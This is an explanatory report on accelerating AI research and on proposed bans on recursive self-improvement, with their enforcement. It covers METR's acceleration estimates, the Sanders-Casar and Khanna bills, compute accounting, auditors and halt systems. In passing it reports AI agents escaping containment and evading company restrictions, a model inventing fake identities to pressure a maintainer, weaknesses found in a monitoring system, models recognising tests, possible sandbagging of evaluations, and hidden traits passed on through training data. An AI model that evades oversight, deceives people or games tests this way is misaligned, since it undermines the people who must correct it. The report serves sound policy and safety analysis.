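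### Why a doubling takes more than twice the research

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra estimates it in three steps:

1. Overall capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms would have to triple for the total to double. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they would have to progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
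2. Algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra's best guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which is close to the calculated figure. But the calculation depends heavily on its second step. If experiments matter less than Cotra assumes, a smaller increase in labour would explain the same progress.

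The third step also shows why a doubling does not prove that the loop will sustain itself. A laboratory that handed much of its research to AI would speed up even if r were 0.7, because it would have gained a large new source of labour. Its progress would then gradually slow again unless the AI kept improving fast enough to offset the harder problems, and one year of faster progress is not enough to tell which will happen.

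### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second measurement comes from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants laboratories to use this measure for shared safety standards.

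*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of those figures for METR, found that the loss began falling much faster in February 2026. Log-perplexity, a common way to express the loss, had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

AI may have helped, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and in the spring of 2026 it solved those problems, applied two years of human research at once and used chips it had already accumulated. That would produce a steep fall without any feedback loop. METR's data start with finished models, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

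A sevenfold speedup also doesn't mean seven times as much progress in what AI can do. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. METR has since noted that two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. It tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use a long answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model can be much better at predicting the next word without gaining as much from writing a long answer.

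### AI-written code

The laboratories' most quoted figures are about how much of their code AI writes. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its programming tool Claude Code. Google has reported that AI generates half of its new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 gave whole files to agents.

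The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the increase implies each researcher gets at least twice as much done. Kwa (2026) reaches that conclusion with several standard economic models, but assumes that a line of AI code is as good and as concise as a human one. Others at METR disagree. A test described in METR's *Notes* gives one reason to doubt the assumption. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark.

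METR (2026) cites surveys in which researchers estimated their own productivity gains. The reported increase was about fourfold among Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview and about twofold in METR's own research, but METR advises caution with both figures. In the Anthropic survey, 4 of 18 people thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. One person changing their answer would move that result by more than five percentage points. METR found similar problems in the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

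These figures put Anthropic between the first and second stages. AI writes most of the code and probably causes much of the acceleration. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". No public evidence points to a closed loop.

### When might people drop out?

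Many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

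Others expect a longer wait. In February 2026 Kwa published a small forecasting model in which AI research reaches 99% automation in around 2032. Erdil, who estimated r for Stockfish, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, after METR's report. Erdil still put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

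Erdil has argued for years that better algorithms depend on growing supplies of computing power, because researchers learn what works by trying it at scale. If so, a million AI researchers in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Supporters of the faster view can answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. The doubling is evidence against a tight limit at today's pace, but it is weaker evidence on whether one would appear at five or ten times that pace, when AI would need to run far more experiments on the same chips.

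The parties also disagree about AI's research judgement. AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and choosing a research direction is not one of them. The Attack Surface, a newsletter that interviewed researchers about RSI, explains that even veteran scientists can't reliably pick the ideas that will transform a field. The right choice is clear only in hindsight, which makes it difficult to train a model to choose. Interviewees inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often sincerely expected recursively improving AI within a few years, while those in universities met more scepticism. Company researchers see unpublished results, but their careers and shares depend on the technology advancing quickly.

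If progress at Anthropic speeds up from two times its old rate to four times while its chip supply grows no faster than before, Erdil's position becomes much harder to defend. If progress stays near twice the old rate, or slows as the easy gains run out, the loop is weaker than Todd and Cotra fear.

### Why this could threaten human control

Supporters of a ban fear that people would lose the ability to correct AI, partly because it could improve so quickly. If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the ninth takes less than a month. By then, if a safety team needed three months to examine a model, several newer generations would have replaced it before the team finished. A company could wait for its safety team, but its competitors might continue development in the meantime.

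*When AI Builds Itself* treats errors that pass from one model to the next as a greater concern than speed. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a harmful tendency that tests miss and its successors inherit. After ten generations, the chance that at least one model has acquired such a tendency is about 18%. Slower research would not change that percentage by itself, but it would give people more time to find the flaw before the next model inherited it. If models also design the tests, a flawed model could design worse tests for its successor.

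Developers share some of this concern. Anthropic, whose research METR found to be accelerating, writes that full RSI might increase the risk of humans losing control. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He concludes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because alignment is uncertain, meaning that AI systems may not reliably pursue the goals people intend.

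Parts of this argument rest on observations. AI research is speeding up in at least one leading laboratory, and AI is probably a major cause. There is also evidence that oversight is imperfect. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI replied that it had patched those that affected systems in use. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. METR's *Notes* describe work by other researchers, who found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, and each generation in a self-improvement loop would depend on such tests to check the next.

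The rest of the argument is inference. People found these failures and could still act on them, and no one has seen a flaw pass through a chain of models that people could no longer correct. The 2% in the example is invented because nobody knows the true figure, or whether models that help with safety research would lower it faster than automation raises it. Whether r exceeds 1 once chips are scarce is just as uncertain. Supporters of a ban don't want to wait for proof, so they have to defend it with probabilities that reasonable people estimate very differently.

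## What would a ban on self-improvement forbid?

Engineers at the leading laboratories already use AI to help build AI, so a ban on self-improvement has to separate that help from the recursive process its supporters fear. The broadest of the proposals so far would judge a model by what it can do, even if nobody uses it for research. Others would look at what the model actually does, or at whether people approved it.

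### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, combines a ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems that might lead to it, and a temporary pause in advanced AI development.

In Sanders and Casar's summary, "superintelligence" includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could "easily" modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Most people would call a machine that matches humans artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use "superintelligence" for something beyond it, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. AI may not be far from the sponsors' threshold. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model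 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the summary's definition already covers a product on sale.

The second ban matters more for self-improvement. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first, which Reason quotes, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Press accounts of the bill describe four others:

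- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sponsors also wanted to ban systems that can subvert a command to shut down, which may be the sixth.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it. A law that regulated only public releases would miss self-improvement almost entirely, because a laboratory could run the whole process without releasing anything. The ban on possession reaches much further, so a university that had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits would be breaking the law by keeping it.

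Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. Suppose early tests suggest that a half-trained model will be able to run AI experiments by itself, and the engineer in charge finishes the training anyway, hoping the tests are wrong. That engineer could be guilty without intending to build a banned system, but someone with no reason to suspect the ability would not be.

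The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Sanders and Casar will therefore almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

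### A "skinny bill" and Khanna's proposal

Casar seems to be planning a smaller bill. In November, the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. Soon afterwards he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A skinny bill will need to define the term, because it would have no list of other traits to rely on.

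Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act targets self-improvement more directly. Khanna summarized the bill for CNBC in late September, and nobody appears to have reported its introduction since. According to Stan, it would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that "on their own" alter their main goals, containment or shutdown controls. Once federal safeguards were in place, a developer could get permission from an agency, so the ban would eventually become a licensing system.

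The ban on tampering with controls is easier to draft than the ban on self-improvement, because a company can list the settings and files that let it shut a model down and record who or what changes them. But the tampering ban addresses a separate danger. Disabling an off switch need not make a model any more capable, and a model could design a much better successor while leaving the switch alone.

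Khanna's criminal penalties are also narrower. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An engineer who misjudged what a model could do would face much less risk of criminal punishment under this bill than under the Sanders-Casar one. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

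### International red lines and a British bill

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already proposed a definition. Their statement would not allow any AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It counts the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. Otherwise, a laboratory could argue that a model that trains its successor has not improved itself. The statement's other red lines concern power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception, and the last three reappear in the Sanders-Casar list.

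More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, but leaves the choice of limits to them. Its examples of what they could prohibit include systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. As of December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

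The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. A year later the institute called for more immediate action in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a response to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models. The title calls for limiting the technique, which is less than a ban.

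The British proposal that Perrigo describes is a private member's bill targeting superintelligent AI. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave self-improvement legal until it produced a forbidden system. If the last few steps were fast, the first clear proof of a violation might be a superintelligence that already existed, and prosecution would then do little good. This weakness helps to explain the list of precursors in the American bill.

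### The incidents behind the bills

In September, the sponsors based much of their case on incidents from that summer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, which became public in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. They sent one another tens of thousands of messages, including one that read "We've found other agents!" OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

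These were serious failures, but escaping from a test environment is not self-improvement, and the sponsors' account does not describe any agent training a model or making itself more capable. A skinny bill that banned only self-improvement would not have applied to the July incident. The hacking trait in the larger bill fits the incident much better. A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also fits much better. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

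The incidents indirectly support a ban on self-improvement. If a company can overlook a thousand agents talking to one another for nearly two weeks, it might also overlook agents making unapproved changes to the next model. A closed loop would also depend on the company's ability to contain the models running it. The incidents are evidence that oversight is weak, but they don't show how close any laboratory is to full RSI.

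### Five practices

An example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose that a laboratory has a frontier model that can design and run most AI experiments by itself, and the laboratory is building a more capable successor. It might use the current model in five ways:

1. Engineers use it as a coding assistant and check what it writes.
2. It watches the successor's training run and adjusts the settings.
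3. It writes some of the text on which the successor trains.
4. It proposes and runs experiments, and a person signs off on each one.
5. It designs, trains and tests the successor, which then starts on the next model with no person approving the steps.

The table applies three of the proposals and an alternative rule written by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, suggests that the sponsors borrow it. Under the rule, developers could freely build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Before building anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control it.

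| Practice | Sanders-Casar bill | Khanna's bill | 2024 red line | Aguirre's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Successor needs approval |
| Tuning a training run | Banned | Unclear | Allowed if people approved it | Successor needs approval |
| Writing training data | Banned | Probably allowed | Allowed if people approved it | Successor needs approval |
| Experiments with sign-off | Banned | Unclear | Allowed | Successor needs approval |
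| Closed loop | Banned | Banned until an agency approves | Forbidden | Successor needs approval, which would be hard to get |

The first column is the same throughout because the Sanders-Casar bill bans the model itself, whatever it is used for. A hospital that used this model only to summarise patients' notes would also be deploying a banned system. If the engineers switched to an older assistant that could only finish lines of code, the first practice would become legal.

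It is harder to say whether the ban covers weaker systems. Software has automatically tuned the settings of training runs for more than a decade, which automates one step in AI research. A court would have to decide whether "automate" covers a single step or only the whole process. The second reading is more sensible, but an engineer who could face 20 years in prison might not want to rely on it.

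Khanna's bill is unclear about the practices in the middle of the table. In Stan's account, the phrase "on their own" applies to models that change their shutdown controls, and it may also apply to models that recursively self-improve. If it does, the fourth practice would be legal as long as a person approved each experiment. Otherwise, a laboratory could break the law even if it approved every step. The final text could clarify this in one sentence.

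The scope of the 2024 red line depends on what people have to approve. A laboratory's director might approve each change, each new model, or the entire project once, at the start. If that single approval were enough, even the closed loop might be legal, although the scientists also required human "assistance", which counts against that reading.

Aguirre's rule applies to what a laboratory is building, regardless of how it does the research. A team of human programmers would need the same approval for the same successor. The rule therefore doesn't require a definition of recursive self-improvement. But an AI that made itself cheaper to run without becoming more capable would need no approval, even if the laboratory then ran ten times as many copies.

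The process-based proposals would mostly allow AI-written training data, which looks like one of the mildest practices but could pass on a flaw that people don't see. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model also came to prefer owls. Nothing in the data mentioned owls, so a person who read every line would not have found the problem. This happened only when the two models started from the same or a closely matched base model, so a successor built from scratch might not inherit such a flaw.

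### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason objects that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that it would cover models already in use. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, whose September press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill.

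The word "greatly" leaves some room for argument, because METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled is uncertain. Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

The trait of deceiving humans might cover even more. If the bill's wording is as broad as Roll Call's paraphrase, it would apply to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 that persuaded most judges in a Turing test that it was the human. Anyone who kept a copy would possess a banned system. The drafters presumably had something worse in mind, such as a model that hides its abilities from its developers. The 2024 scientists' statement more narrowly addresses systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross another red line.

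The sponsors could answer that they partly intend the ban to cover current models. They want a pause because they think companies are losing control of models that exist now. Their summary also has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model with a banned trait might be able to return once that trait is removed.

That answer works better for some traits than for others. A company can train a model to refuse to help with bioweapons and still sell most of what the model does. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because that research is largely programming, mathematics and experimental design. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But a general model good enough to speed up medical research may well be good enough to speed up AI research too. He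 would probably need an exemption for general models used in medicine, or a way to offer them without the banned skills.

The complaint about punishing potential harm is weaker, because governments already ban the unlicensed possession of nuclear material without waiting for someone to build a bomb. The better objection is that nobody can test for the capacity to "greatly accelerate" research as reliably as inspectors can identify plutonium with an instrument. Marcus similarly calls the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking. A developer could train its model to do badly on the official test. The words "easily be modified" in the sponsors' definition of superintelligence would help against that trick, but they would also make it harder for an honest developer to know whether a model was legal.

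### Too broad, permanent and unilateral?

Marcus supports much of what Sanders and Casar want. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But he opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI", which he thinks would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also objects that the proposal neglects present harms in favour of hypothetical ones. He wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the bill's text was published, but the final version kept the ban on superintelligence.

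Some AI safety campaigners also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was needed.

The sponsors answer the criticism that the United States would be acting alone by saying that their bill would make international agreements and export controls official American policy. Sanders also urged President Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry object to a compulsory pause at home without a treaty, but he replies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

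The sponsors also argue that they are only holding companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. This is a good argument for a compulsory pause when safeguards fail, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

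None of these versions of the ban would bind a foreign laboratory without a treaty, and Marcus's worry about rivals is plausible. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Marcus prefers Aguirre's rule because it gives companies a standard to meet, and therefore a reason to invest in meeting it. Under a permanent ban, a developer that solved the control problem would still need an act of Congress to proceed. The rule and the ban might not differ much for several years. If developers can't yet show that their models will stay within limits, a "high assurance" requirement would stop frontier development as firmly as a ban. The main difference is that an agency could lift the restriction when the evidence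 improved, or too early under pressure from industry.

### Would a narrower definition still catch the danger?

The obvious compromise is a narrow bill that bans only the fifth practice. It could forbid a developer to let an AI system design and train a frontier model at least as capable as itself, and then put the new model to the same work, unless a person has approved it first. Coding assistants, automatic tuning and supervised experiments would still be allowed. It would also be fairly clear to engineers what they may not do, which makes a criminal penalty easier to justify.

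But a ban this narrow would hardly slow AI research at first. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without any public evidence of a closed loop, so the ban would probably have allowed everything METR measured. It would do little for supporters who mainly fear the speed of AI research until laboratories were ready to remove people from the research altogether.

The law would do more to stop errors passing from one model to the next, provided that the person approving each model checks it for flaws. In the earlier example, a 2% risk per model led to an 18% chance of an inherited flaw within ten generations. If the approver catches half of those flaws, the chance falls to about 10%. If they sign without looking, it stays at 18%.

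People could realistically end up signing off on code changes without reading them. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, so someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes then would need a full working day to read them as carefully now. The company could have another model read the code, but the person would then be basing their approval on one AI's review of another's work.

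A better draft would therefore define approval. It could require a named employee to approve each new model after seeing what had changed and the results of tests that the previous model did not design. It could also borrow from the monitoring bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, which would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI research work they complete without human review. If nearly all of it went unreviewed, the employee's approval would mean very little.

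The law could instead set a numerical limit, such as by banning any model that doubles the speed of a laboratory's research. That would settle the meaning of "greatly", but the measurements are too rough for a criminal case. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, with a confidence interval that extends above 2. The result also depends on whether the limit counts only the speedup caused by AI. If Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, then AI multiplied its speed by only about 1.6, which is under the limit.

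A waiting period might address the danger better than either. A developer could use its current models for research freely, but it could not use a new frontier model for AI research until independent testers had examined it. If testing took three months, a laboratory could go through at most four generations a year, however fast its models worked. The rule would apply even if people approved every experiment, so it would also cover the fourth practice when approval had become a formality. It would be easier to check than a rule about who made which decision, since it depends mainly on when the developer started using a model for AI research.

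The testers could still miss a flaw, as they might under any version of the ban. A laboratory could also make a lot of progress within one generation by running more copies of its existing model. The waiting period would limit how often a new model could start to help develop the next one, but the research in between could continue to speed up.

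## How could anyone tell that a laboratory was breaking a ban on self-improvement?

Automated AI research happens before any release, on the same computers that a company uses for its ordinary work. Suppose a thousand copies of a model are writing code in a data centre. Some are fixing the billing page, some are repairing a safety filter, and some are redesigning how the next model learns. From outside, the building looks much the same whichever task they are doing. Even an inspector inside would have to read the files and ask what they were for.

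The offence would also usually be a matter of degree. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and most of the proposals would let a laboratory use some AI to develop its next model. An inspector would therefore need to establish how much of the research AI did and whether people approved it. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic floated a coordinated pause, it conceded that laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the company really wanted to slow down, and without inspection outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

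### Accounts of computing power

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish accounts of how they use their chips. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow AI development. Their scheme has three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and whether the output feeds into training.
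2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that help to make models more capable and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the share of computing power that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on research that does little for capabilities, such as some safety work. They suggest capping capabilities research at 15%.

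Hiding a large research programme would be hard, because an auditor could compare the logged total with the number of chips the company owns and the electricity they draw. Mislabelling the research would be easier. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research, and they would count work that helps both safety and capabilities. A company whose true share was 18% could appear to meet the cap by relabelling a sixth of that work. The accounts also would not show whether a closed loop or a team of human scientists did the research, since both could use the same number of chips.

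A California bill shows how much depends on the details. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. From April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research, though the bill does not yet specify the percentage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they list several gaps:

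- Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and would naturally choose the method that gave the lowest share.
- Independent checks of the accounts would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit anyone in the meantime.
- The cap ignores models trained with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a company might move its research to smaller models.
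- Start-ups could do AI research with the large developers' models, and the results might find their way back.

### Logs and signatures

A log of experiments would come closer to showing a closed loop. It could record which model proposed each experiment, which model wrote the code, and which employee approved it. An auditor could pick experiments at random and ask the named employees to explain what had changed and why. If 5% of experiments had no genuine approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, even if the company had run many thousands. This works only if the log is complete, and leaving an experiment out of a log is easier than hiding a building full of chips.

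A law could also require a person to sign off on each large training run. Laboratories start far fewer of these runs than ordinary experiments, and each one uses so many chips that an auditor would notice missing paperwork. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, supports requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an "aspirational north star". A legislature could make the documents compulsory now and raise the standard of proof later.

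Requiring a person to sign off on large training runs would not cover the research done between them. AI could make a hundred minor discoveries in a month of small experiments, and the person approving the next large run would see only the finished training recipe.

### Auditors in the building

According to Stan, Khanna's bill would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, who would report directly to a new federal agency. A resident auditor can combine pieces of evidence that mean little separately. For example, if the accounts show a surge in safety research but the safety team says it has been quiet, someone should check what the chips are being used for.

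Two companies already accept a weaker version. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the access that employees have, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Those limits mattered almost at once, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of the company's research. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, which is one of the figures an inspector would most want.

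In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

An earlier exercise had similar limits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before answering. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each product launch. A law on self-improvement would also need checks at intervals, since a laboratory could run a closed loop for months without launching anything.

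A statute could require the same access but change who controls the findings. Auditors could send the agency a full report and publish a redacted one, which would protect trade secrets without keeping evidence from the regulator. The law could also fix the scope of the audit, so that a company could not drop an awkward check halfway through. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit such evaluators, and adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a White House accord has recommended similar steps. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

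### Whistleblowers

Employees can notice things that a few auditors would miss, such as an approval process that nobody takes seriously. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic dangers, but only if they work on assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer on a pretraining team might not be covered, despite being among the first who would see a closed loop of self-improvement.

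A ban would need to protect all staff and contractors who report violations, and to let them show confidential files to the agency. It should also override private agreements that discourage them from speaking out. Until 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned, under OpenAI's exit agreements, if they criticised the company.

Whistleblowing would become less useful as laboratories automated more of their research. A laboratory with a thousand researchers has many potential witnesses. If AI did nearly all the research, only a few people might know enough to report a violation, and they might be the ones who had approved it.

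### Tests of research ability

*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a bill under which federal evaluations before a frontier model's release would directly test whether it can do AI research by itself. The usual method is to give a model and human experts the same research tasks and compare the results. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, used seven such tasks. The best AI agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had 32 hours. A legal test would therefore have to specify how long the model works and how much computing power it gets, because both can change the result.

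These tests measure a model's abilities, not how a laboratory uses it. They would be central evidence under the Sanders-Casar bill, which bans the ability itself. Under a ban on closed loops, a high score would only help inspectors decide where to look. A low score would be weaker evidence, because some models can recognise a test and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. Testing before release would also be too late if the model had already spent months helping to build its successor.

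### Powers to halt a run

Once an auditor finds a violation, someone must be able to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of staff deciding to intervene, and it is designed to stop output if it fails. OpenAI's training now runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

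A fast halt system doesn't speed up detection. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its escaped agents in July, so a system that works in 35 seconds would have saved little of that time.

OpenAI has also shown that a leading company can pause work and then resume it. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two reasons for concern, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might cross OpenAI's most serious threshold for hacking ability. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards it has adopted since.

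A statute could require every frontier developer to keep a similar register of running jobs and to prove in drills that it can stop them. Amodei would let the government block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. An unjustified halt would at least be reversible, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could restart from the last one, losing mainly time.

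### Can the limit be a number?

A numerical limit would leave officials with less to argue about. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed a threshold.

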